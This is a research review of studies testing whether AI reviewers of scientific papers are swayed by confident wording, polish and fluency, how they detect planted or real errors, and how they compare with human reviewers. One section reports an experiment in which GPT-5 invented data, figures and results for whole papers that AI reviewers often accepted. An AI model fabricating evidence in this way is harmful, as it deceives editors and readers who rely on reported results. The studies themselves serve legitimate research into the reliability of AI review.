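Sonnet 5 rated both versions below the original, as it tends to do with rewrites. Even changes to vocabulary and syntax, which had no effect on the other reviewers as a group, lowered its ratings by about 0.13 points. The assertive version did no worse than that, while the cautious version lost about a third of a point more. Assertive wording therefore seems not to have helped with Sonnet 5, and cautious wording lowered its ratings.

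Authors would therefore have done best, on average, to leave their papers unchanged if Sonnet 5 was screening them, but would have gained from an assertive rewrite if GPT-5 mini was. They rarely know which model will screen their paper, so such a rewrite is of limited use.

Rewrites by Opus 4.8 produced larger differences between the stronger and weaker versions than rewrites by GPT-5.5. The largest average gain in the study, 0.93 points, came from Opus 4.8 strengthening the evidence framing for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

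### Stricter instructions

Ming Li and colleagues also tried strict reviewing instructions that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the AI reviewers remained sensitive to wording.

The team concludes that strict instructions don't consistently change this sensitivity. That is a fair description of the individual reviewers, some of which became more sensitive and others less. The pooled figures look slightly worse:

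| Gap between stronger and weaker version | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Most of the increase for evidence framing came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers, Gemini's gap grew from 0.30 points under standard instructions to 1.11 under strict ones. One possible reason is that Gemini gave the original papers an average of 7.7 under standard instructions, which left little room for higher ratings. The strict instructions lowered that average to 6.5, which left more room. Another possible reason is that a demand for concrete evidence favours a paper that keeps pointing to its evidence.

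The strict instructions also set a higher standard for everything else, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of telling a model to ignore presentation. An instruction not to *reward* presentation also doesn't address the penalty for cautious writing, which is the larger part of the effect for novelty and scope.

Strict instructions did bring GPT-5.5's ratings closer to human ratings. Under standard instructions, all five AI reviewers were more generous than the human ones. With strict instructions, GPT-5.5's average went from 0.60 points above the human average to 0.14 below it, and its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.62. With only 120 papers, the rise in correlation may be partly luck.

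### All six features at once

Strengthening all six features in a single rewrite raised ratings by only 0.20 points on average, whereas the changes from strengthening each feature separately sum to 0.96. The gain from the combined rewrite was 0.38 points with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and almost nothing (0.03) with GPT-5.5.

Even with Opus 4.8, the combined rewrite did no better than stronger evidence framing alone. Under strict instructions, evidence framing gained 0.56 points and the combined rewrite 0.46; under standard instructions, the figures were 0.32 and 0.29. Perhaps the rewriter made each change less thoroughly when it had six to make, or perhaps formal language and broad scope cancelled some of the benefit.

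Running the combined rewrite a second time raised Opus 4.8's gains to 0.41 and 0.62 points, and a third pass added little. Giving the rewriter a review of its first attempt was slightly worse on average than an unguided second pass. Yang and colleagues, in contrast, found that adapting to reviews added about half a point. The results may differ because Ming Li and colleagues provided only one review, from the rewriting model, which usually wasn't the model that gave the final rating, and because they kept every result instead of only the revisions that scored better.

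### Confident and cautious versions of 504 papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied fewer features but used more papers, half of them accepted by ICLR 2026 and half rejected. All six of their AI reviewers gave the confident version a higher average rating than the cautious one:

| AI reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Difference in average rating | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
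|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The study emphasises the ratio of the first two columns, which is 7.0 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.9 for GLM4.7. By that ratio, Sonnet 4.6 looks far more biased, but the average difference in rating was almost twice as large for GLM4.7. The average difference is a better guide to the size of the effect, because the ratio depends heavily on noise. An erratic reviewer will often rate the cautious version higher by chance, which lowers the ratio.

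Confident wording still has a serious effect on Sonnet 4.6. It got 21.0% of papers over the acceptance threshold when cautious wording did not, and the reverse happened for only 2.8%. Of the reviewers, Sonnet 4.6 also gave the ratings closest to the human ones, so a model can agree with people and still have this bias.

The result doesn't seem to depend on details of the set-up. It held for both accepted and rejected papers with every reviewer except Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose preference was not significant for rejected papers. Sonnet 4.6 also kept its preference when the researchers cut its reviewing instructions to a few essentials.

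### Native-like English made no overall difference

The same researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in English typical of native speakers and again in English typical of non-native speakers. The native-like version had more varied vocabulary and syntax and a wider range of stock academic phrases. None of the six reviewers' overall ratings differed significantly between the two versions, and the averages were never more than about 0.1 points apart.

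On individual criteria, four of the six reviewers gave the native-like version higher scores for clarity, but its scores for soundness, significance and evidence barely changed, which is how a reviewer should treat good English. But all six gave the confidently worded version higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same.

Ming Li and colleagues similarly found that novelty stance and evidence framing affected the scores for contribution and soundness more than the score for presentation. AI reviewers seem to take assertive writing as a sign of better science more than of better writing.

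For 126 papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues combined the two kinds of rewriting, which allowed a direct contest between confidence and fluency. They compared a version in native-like but cautious English with one in non-native-like but confident English:

| AI reviewer | Native-like and cautious rated higher | Non-native-like and confident rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 24% |
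| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 39% |
| Gemma3 | 12% | 37% |
| Qwen3 VL | 7% | 33% |
| GLM4.7 | 27% | 48% |

The confident version won with every reviewer, and the result was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Confidence had a larger effect than fluency, but the main experiment also varied confidence much more. The cautious versions had 17 times as many hedges as the confident ones, while a standard measure of vocabulary diversity differed by only about 10% between the native-like and non-native-like versions.

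The non-native-like versions also contained no grammatical errors, because the instructions ruled them out. Ming Li and colleagues asked for simpler prose, not clumsy prose. So neither study shows what happens to a paper with bad English. More polish doesn't seem to help papers that are already correct and readable.

### Reward for boldness or penalty for caution?

The average ratings of the original papers help to show how much of the gap is a reward for boldness and how much is a penalty for caution:

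| AI reviewer | Confident | Original | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 5.29 | 4.52 |
| Gemma3 | 7.24 | 7.12 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM4.7 | 6.12 | 6.28 | 5.34 |

The cautious version scored significantly lower than the original with all six reviewers. The confident version scored significantly higher with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma3, by at most 0.12 points, and significantly lower with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At first sight, cautious wording lowers a submission's score with AI reviewers, while confident wording does little to raise it.

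The cautious versions differed much more from the originals than the confident ones did, with the frequencies of hedges and boosters changing by about 13 per 1,000 words compared with only 2. Gemma3 took off 0.39 points for the cautious versions and added 0.12 for the confident ones, so boldness had the larger effect per changed word. The study doesn't rule out a larger gain for much bolder papers.

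There may not be much room to make papers in this field sound more confident. The original papers already had slightly more boosters than hedges, and the confident versions could remove fewer than one hedge per 1,000 words. Authors might gain more from confident wording in a field where hedging is normal.

Another weakness of the comparison with the originals is that the rewriting itself may have lowered ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated both versions at least half a point below the original, possibly because the rewriter also deleted every mention of an appendix. The AI reviewers never saw the appendices, but a sentence pointing to extra experiments or a proof could still have raised the original's rating. If the rewriting did lower ratings, the comparison understates the reward for boldness and overstates the penalty for caution.

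The separate changes that Macharla Vasu and colleagues made to hedges and boosters, using word lists and simple rules, give more direct evidence. Three of the reviewers rated these versions of all 504 papers:

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | No clear effect | Lower | No clear effect |
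| Boosters added to the cautious version | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Adding hedges lowered every reviewer's ratings, which suggests a penalty for caution. Removing boosters affected only Sonnet 4.6's ratings, so there is little sign that words like "clearly" and "demonstrates" raise ratings much by themselves.

The third row is surprising because adding boosters made cautious papers do worse. Inserting words by rule probably produces many awkward, slightly contradictory sentences, such as ones saying that something "clearly may" be true. This also weakens the evidence from the first row, since the added hedges may have made the text clumsy too. For Sonnet 4.6, hedges came with a larger drop than boosters, but the researchers also inserted about three times as many hedges.

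Ming Li and colleagues' results are useful here because they don't rely on inserted words. The cautious novelty stance lowered scores by 0.35 points, while the assertive one raised them by 0.19, and scope framing had a similar imbalance. A general penalty for rewriting can't explain this, because the vocabulary rewrites, which give a rough idea of the effect of rewriting alone, had an average effect close to zero. The rewriters may still have gone further in the cautious direction, and the study doesn't report a count of hedges and boosters that would help check this. Evidence framing had no such imbalance, with a gain of 0.29 and a loss of 0.30.

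The two studies also agree closely about particular model families. Sonnet 5 took 0.11 points off for an assertive stance and 0.48 for a cautious one. Sonnet 4.6 took 0.10 off for confident wording and 0.51 for cautious wording. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap between confident and cautious versions in both studies. The studies used different rewriters and instructions, so the agreement is unlikely to be the product of one set-up.

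The penalty for heavy caution is well established. Some reviewers, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemma3, probably also reward boldness, but that effect is smaller in these data. Hedging every claim can therefore hurt a submission much more than adding boosters to already confident prose would help it.

### Is the penalty unfair?

The cautious versions had a hedge about every 74 words. Few authors hedge that often, and a human expert might also wonder why the researchers sound so unsure of their own results.

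Heavy hedging can also change a paper's meaning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with passages from their own paper. One passage originally described a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". In the cautious version, the framework is only "seeking to preserve" that content. A reviewer could reasonably give this weaker claim less credit.

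Where the original says that a rewrite *should* preserve the scientific content, the confident version says that it *does*, which turns a requirement into a finding without any new evidence. Yet all six AI reviewers gave confident versions higher scores for soundness and evidence than cautious ones.

So some of the gap may be deserved, but there is no obvious reason for the bolder version to win so regularly. Constant hedging misrepresents strong evidence, but when a paper overstates weak results, a more cautious version is more accurate and should be rated at least as highly. Neither study sorted its papers by how well the original claims fitted the evidence. Doing so would show whether AI reviewers mark down only unnecessary hedging or caution in general, and only the second would give honest authors reason to worry.

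### Titles, self-praise and authors' names

There is much less evidence on other surface cues. According to Ming Li and colleagues, *TRAP* (Du, 2025) found that changing the style of a title can change the score an AI reviewer gives to the same abstract. The effect is probably weaker for full papers, because the title is a much smaller part of the text.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriter to avoid promotional or exaggerated claims, so their results don't show whether open self-praise, which is bolder than confident wording, sways an LLM reviewer. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect reason for concern. The team had a system based on GPT-4o select papers from all 290 submissions to WASA 2024, a conference on wireless computing and AI. Its choices overlapped with the papers that people had accepted by only 38.6%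 on average, and the team concluded from two follow-up experiments that the system lacked independent judgment. A reviewer like that could easily believe a paper's praise of itself. But low agreement with human decisions can have many other causes, and GPT-4o is an old model.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite *Justice in Judgment* (2026), which several of them co-wrote, as evidence that authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history bias AI reviewers. This matters most for journals and funders that don't hide authors' identities. Both studies of wording removed names and affiliations before the reviews, so prestige can't explain their results.

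## Can AI reviewers tell sound work from work that only looks sound?

AI reviewers can tell the difference to some extent. The better systems find most of the serious errors that researchers plant in papers as a test. But an AI reviewer that describes a problem doesn't always lower its score, and AI reviewers from 2025 accepted papers with invented results more readily than real papers. Comments and scores therefore need separate tests, and most of the encouraging results are for comments.

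### Papers with invented results

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete papers on AI topics without running any experiments. For each one, the model invented data, made figures and tables from it, and wrote the text around them. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then rated each paper, and their average rating determined whether it was accepted. GPT-5 never saw the reviews, so it couldn't tailor the papers to them.

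To set realistic acceptance thresholds, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, which accepted 31.73% of its papers. A threshold of 7 came closest to that rate. The team also used a threshold of 6.667, because real papers scoring at least that had an estimated even chance of acceptance.

| Main feature of the invented paper | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | Integrity concern from at least one reviewer |
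|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable choice of comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Flawless formatting and terminology | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

On average, 47% of the invented papers passed the threshold of 7, compared with about a third of real submissions. Many were close to the threshold. Acceptance was 15 to 18 percentage points higher at the lower of the two thresholds, even though they are only a third of a point apart, the smallest possible gap between averages of three whole-number ratings.

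These results are alarming for a venue that relies on AI alone, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that presentation sways AI reviewers. If invented numbers are plausible and consistent, nobody can tell from the text that the experiment never took place. Human experts might have accepted many of these papers too, but the team didn't ask any to review them. A reviewer that takes the results as given should also reward extraordinary gains, because they would be a merit if they were true.

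The papers with biased comparisons or faulty proofs are a better test, because a careful reader could find those problems in the text. These papers had the lowest acceptance rates, but they still did about as well as real submissions. It is hard to say how much any one feature helped, because the experiment had no invented papers without a special feature. The neatly formatted papers are probably the closest substitute for that baseline, and the papers claiming extraordinary gains beat them by 23 points.

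### Raising a concern and accepting anyway

GPT-5 also classified the reviews by whether they raised a concern about the paper's integrity. The o3 model raised one for 26 to 51% of papers, depending on the type, while the other two reviewers did so for at most 8%.

Even when o3 raised a concern about a paper, it gave a score high enough for acceptance about a third of the time. For three of the six types, o4-mini gave an acceptance-level score to every paper it raised a concern about, but it raised concerns so rarely that this was only about two to five papers per type.

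Jiang and colleagues call this a conflict between concern and acceptance. Some cases may be less contradictory than that sounds, because a reviewer can reasonably recommend acceptance while asking the authors to clarify something. Testing whether concerns lowered o3's scores at all would require comparing these papers with papers whose reviews contained no concerns.

The team then gave the reviewers 50 real and 50 invented papers and explicitly asked them to say whether each was at risk of being fabricated, in addition to writing their usual reviews. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. This suggests that the integrity check had little influence on the score. However, the acceptance rates combine real and invented papers, so the additional acceptances may have been real papers.

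o3 flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. At these rates, if a conference received 10,000 submissions and 100 were invented, o3 would catch 82 of them and wrongly flag more than 4,400 real papers. Fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be invented. The other two models flagged no invented papers in this test.

More reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of a wrong decision when M independent reviewers each give a rating between a and b:

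P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

σ² is the variance of a single rating, and γ is the distance between the paper's expected rating and the threshold. The bound shrinks as M grows. But a "wrong" decision here means one that differs from what the same reviewers would decide without random noise. If they all overrate invented papers, adding reviewers makes that mistake more consistent.

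### Errors planted in real papers

A cleaner way to test whether AI reviewers respond to substance is to add flaws to published papers. Biswas and colleagues did this for the AAAI review system. They had an LLM insert 783 flaws, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference, and a judge model checked whether the resulting review explicitly identified the flaw. They compared the full multi-stage system with a single review prompt.

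| Type of flaw | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

So an elaborate system finds about 50% more flaws than a simple one. This matters for interpreting the rewriting experiments, because their reviewers mostly resembled the single prompt. Both versions were best at finding technical errors and worst at finding problems with a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance identified 53% of those problems, but some of them were left out of the final review.

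The test counts only whether a review mentions the planted flaw, so a system that writes longer reviews with more complaints has more chances to succeed. The results don't show how many of its other complaints were wrong.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, graded planted errors by seriousness. An LLM mapped the claims, evidence and methods of each of 257 conference papers as a network. The team then inserted 1,164 contradictions, some at a paper's main claim and others several links away. Their own review system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper in three passes before writing the review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim, about four times as many as the best existing system.

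All the systems found fewer errors the further those errors were from the main claim, so they were generally better at catching the ones that mattered most. The choice of model explains part of the new system's lead, because one of the older systems improved considerably when the team switched it from a GPT model to Claude. The 70% is also somewhat generous, since the system wrote four reviews per paper and got credit for an error if any one of them caught it.

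Real errors were much harder to find. The team also tested the systems on papers that authors had withdrawn, using their stated reasons for withdrawal as the answer key. The new system identified the exact reason in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. The older systems identified the exact reason in 2 to 9% of cases and a similar problem in 5 to 18%.

Some of this drop comes from the material. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning. The stated reasons for withdrawal can also be vague. One author cited only a flaw in Lemma 9, and the AI review said the lemma's correctness was not convincingly established, but the judge didn't count this as an exact match. Planted errors may also be easier to spot because some disrupt the flow of the text, as human raters found for 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions.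 Sonnet 4 is an old model, and newer ones may find more, but success on planted errors seems to be a poor guide to success on genuine ones.

Neither benchmark measures how far the score falls when a paper contains a flaw, which matters most for triage. Measuring this would need meaning-preserving edits as controls, like those Dycke and Gurevych used in their test of faulty reasoning.

### LLM-written papers against human ones

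*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. A simulated committee, also running on a DeepSeek model, accepted every paper with an average rating of at least 6. It accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

The average ratings differed much less, at 6.21 against 5.94. Many papers must have been close to the threshold, so this small gap had a large effect on decisions.

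The papers in each pair shared a topic but differed in ideas, methods and results, so the committee's preference for the LLM papers doesn't show that it preferred their style. More importantly, the LLM had predicted its results instead of running experiments. Real experiments often produce exceptions and disappointing numbers, which predicted results can leave out. The committee may therefore have preferred the LLM papers for their apparent substance. Self-preference could also have contributed, although reviewers using GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

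To check the result, Rui Li and colleagues asked human readers to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. The readers chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM paper in 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with 17 judgements against 10, which is too few to show that people prefer human papers. But the results suggest that people didn't share the committee's strong preference for these LLM papers.

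A separate test in the same study is more informative about style. An LLM polished human papers paragraph by paragraph and was supposed to preserve their content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the gap in ratings between LLM and human papers. The papers started below the average for human papers, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean, but that alone wouldn't make ratings rise with the share of text polished.

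The committee also seemed to undervalue papers about risk, bias and other critical topics. Human-written papers tended to get lower ratings the more negative keywords their abstracts contained, while LLM-written papers tended to get higher ones. Rui Li and colleagues attribute this to negative framing, since the LLM abstracts kept a positive tone whatever their topic. That explanation is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it because the papers also differed in quality and content.

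### Predicting conference decisions

Researchers also test AI reviewers by checking whether their scores predict which papers a conference accepts. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that each had at least one human review and at least one AI-generated review. The average human rating predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI rating.

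AUC stands for "area under the curve", but it has a simple meaning. If A is a randomly chosen accepted paper and R a randomly chosen rejected one, then

AUC = P(A scores higher than R) + ½ P(A and R score the same).

A coin flip gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three accepted papers have scores of 8, 6 and 5, and three rejected ones have 6, 4 and 3. Of the nine possible pairs, the accepted paper scores higher in seven, ties in one and loses in one, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Adding three points to every score wouldn't change the AUC, so the generosity of AI reviews doesn't explain their lower AUC.

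Acceptance is an imperfect standard, though, because a decision can be wrong about a paper's merit. It is also partly circular, because the people who made the decisions had read these reviews. Most of the reviews were human, so human ratings would predict the decisions fairly well even if the ratings had nothing to do with merit. AI-generated reviews, which reviewers had submitted as their own, also influenced the decisions, but there were fewer of them.

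The human average probably also benefits from covering more ratings per paper, since only about a fifth of all reviews were fully AI-generated. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread among accepted and rejected papers, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.710 corresponds to d ≈ 0.78, and 0.822 to d ≈ 1.31. Even if all the spread within each group were random noise, closing that gap by averaging would take about 2.8 times as many ratings.

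In addition, the AI-text detector classified only the text of each review, and some reviewers may have let an LLM write the review but chosen the rating themselves. For these reasons, the gap of 0.112 is reasonable evidence that AI reviews tracked ICLR's decisions less well, but it isn't a clean measure of how much worse AI is at judging papers.

Other figures for agreement vary widely. In a simulation, Baumann and colleagues found that AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores but at 0.49 with each other. Ratings inferred from reviews written by Teo and colleagues' system correlated with human ratings at 0.43 to 0.59, depending on the conference, and Ming Li's team found a correlation of 0.62 for GPT-5.5 under strict instructions. The last two tests deliberately included many strong and many weak papers, which makes agreement easier. Model and system design probably also affect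 the results.

Citations are a less circular standard than acceptance. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found that ratings by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, correlated at 0.21 with a paper's citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human ratings. For identifying the most-cited 1% of papers in a field, the model's AUC was 0.600 and the human reviewers' was 0.573. All these figures are low. The model may also have learned during training which papers became famous, information the original reviewers couldn't have had. Citations measure attention, which unsound papers can also attract.

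### Scoring from the abstract alone

If an AI reviewer examines a paper's evidence, it should judge much better with the full text than with the abstract, which contains mostly claims. Akella and colleagues tested five open-weight models with abstracts alone and with full texts, using more than 26,000 papers for the abstract-only test. The table shows the average distance between the models' ratings and the human rating on a ten-point scale.

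| Model | Title, keywords and abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 3.50 | 3.09 |

Giving the models the full text reduced their error by only 0.06 points on average, and Llama 3.3 did worse with it. The models may have based their ratings mostly on the abstract's claims, which would explain this result.

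But the size of the error mainly reflects how high the models' ratings were. With the full text, average ratings for the nine models in that condition ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, far above typical human ratings. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would have the same error in both conditions without relying on the abstract. The models' ratings also had a correlation of about 0.15 or less with human ratings in either condition. They barely ranked the papers, so they reveal little about which part of a paper matters most.

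Lin Li's experiment is better evidence that AI reviewers rely on a paper's claims, because rewriting only the abstract raised the soundness score. A useful complement would be to leave the abstract unchanged and damage the paper's results.

Akella and colleagues also report that the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers people had rated lowest, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 points on those rated 7 or higher. This pattern doesn't support their conclusion that LLMs judge good papers reasonably well, because a reviewer that always answered 8 would produce it too. For triage, the large errors on weak papers matter most, since a first screening is supposed to stop those papers.

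The models' stated confidence wouldn't help an editor find these mistakes. When the models had the full text, nearly all their confidence scores were between 0.7 and 1.0, whether the rating was accurate or far too high.

### Reviews that people prefer

The case for AI reviewers rests mostly on the content of their reviews. In the AAAI survey, respondents rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered, and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents rated AI reviews worse on three criteria, judging them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

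Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Flaws of significance were also the hardest to find in the error-detection test.

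Respondents to this voluntary survey knew which review came from the AI, and this may have affected their ratings. Authors were more favourable than committee members, perhaps because they cared more about useful suggestions than help with a decision.

King and Worthington held the AI to a much higher standard. They compared its reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers, from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once under the human reviewers' guidelines and without tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 judged the AI and human reviews against each other, and former journal editors judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was the AI's.

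King and Worthington report that the AI reviews beat the human ones by wide margins on every criterion, cited no fabricated sources, and made incorrect claims about a third as often. This is the best evidence so far that a current model can write a better review than an expert. The finding on incorrect claims conflicts with the AAAI survey, but that survey covered a system running on a 2025 model and recorded opinions rather than checked claims.

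Evidence from journals is mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI-written reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

### Polish in the rating of reviews

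An LLM judge that compares reviews may itself respond to polish. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested this with 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and six LLM rewrites of each. The rewrites were meant to keep every judgement and argument and change only the wording. People who compared 50 of the pairs decided 94% of the time that both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

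GPT-5-mini then scored all the reviews on 29 content measures taken from earlier studies. Rewriting significantly changed the average score on 23 of them. Only seven of the 29 met the study's standard for robustness, which required strong evidence that the average change was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences.

Polishing reviews raised some scores and lowered others. The rewritten reviews gained 0.38 points for comprehensiveness and 0.37 for objectivity on a five-point scale, but lost 1.19 points for analytical depth on a ten-point scale that compares each review with a human-written one. The most stable measures covered concrete features, such as how many insights a review contained or whether it criticised the methods, while broad impressions of quality were less stable.

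The statistical tests treat all 4,044 rewrites as independent, although each review appears six times. The tests therefore overstate the certainty of the smaller changes, but the large changes are still reliable.

King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style affected the verdicts, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These precautions, along with the human editors, make it harder to dismiss their result as a preference for AI prose.

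### From good comments to a reliable score

Even if AI reviews are better than human ones, their scores may still be unreliable. Like the AAAI pilot, King and Worthington's study didn't test whether an AI can decide which papers deserve to pass, because the Harvard service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal.

Commenting and scoring require different skills. An author can ignore a mistaken comment, and one important correction can make a long review worthwhile. To score a paper, a reviewer has to weigh every strength and weakness against the others, so one that finds the right problems but misjudges their importance can write a useful review and still give a bad score. AAAI respondents complained about this kind of misjudgement.

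Authors' satisfaction isn't a good measure of rigour either. Teo and colleagues collected feedback from 38 sessions in which researchers used the system on their own papers. The researchers agreed with 92% of the strengths they rated, but only 68% of the weaknesses. They also tended to find more critical reviews less helpful (correlation −0.29), although with so few sessions this could be chance.

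## Are human reviewers less easily swayed?

The evidence doesn't settle whether human reviewers are less easily swayed than AI reviewers. Presentation affects human judgements of research too, but the experiments on people used different texts and changed them in different ways from the experiments on AI reviewers, and most of the human readers weren't experts in the field they were judging.

### Non-standard English

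Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, came closest to real peer review. They had one native Chinese speaker translate four conference-style abstracts on speech and language research into Chinese and another translate them back into English, then edited the results. The new versions kept the scientific content and were meant to be easy to understand, but their grammar was clearly not standard academic English ("development of the tone in bilingual child"). Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale without knowing anything about its authors.

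The non-standard versions got lower ratings (p = 0.048), and the estimated effect is large. If the statistical model used the usual logit link, their odds of reaching any given rating were about a quarter of those for the standard versions.

The team calls its evidence inconclusive. Of the 96 people who received a working survey, 37 rated all four abstracts, 16 rated some and 43 rated none. Because of a set-up error, half the participants saw only standard English, and only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. Only one of those two did clearly better in standard English. Among people who finished the survey, the effect was in the same direction but no longer significant (p = 0.18). The team also didn't check whether readers understood the non-standard versions equally well, so some of the lower ratings could reflect real confusion.

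According to *Science over language*, scientists from countries with low English proficiency face language-related rejections 2.6 times as often as native speakers. That figure doesn't come from an experiment, and such a rejection can be fair if the writing is unclear.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that native-like English made no difference to AI reviewers. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are fairer than human ones, because the non-native-like versions contained no grammatical errors.

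### An equation that makes no sense

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read two published abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence announcing a mathematical model. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in context.

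The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the gain depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The overall gain is about 5% of the scale, the same share as the 0.45 points that one automatic rewrite added to AI review scores. This comparison is very rough because the people saw only abstracts, 88% had a master's degree rather than a PhD, and few are likely to have been experts on either topic. The extra sentence also changed the content as well as the presentation, by claiming that the researchers had developed a model.

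General experience did not protect readers, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Knowledge of the relevant subject may matter more. Eriksson cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. If subject knowledge does help, reviewers matched to papers in their own field should be harder to impress than these participants were. However, the technical group in Eriksson's study was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points.

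### Long words and famous names

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's experiments suggest that such language has the opposite effect.

In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer combined each decision and the student's confidence in it into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67. Replacing every third noun, verb or adjective with its longest synonym lowered the average to −0.17, and replacing all of them lowered it to −2.1.

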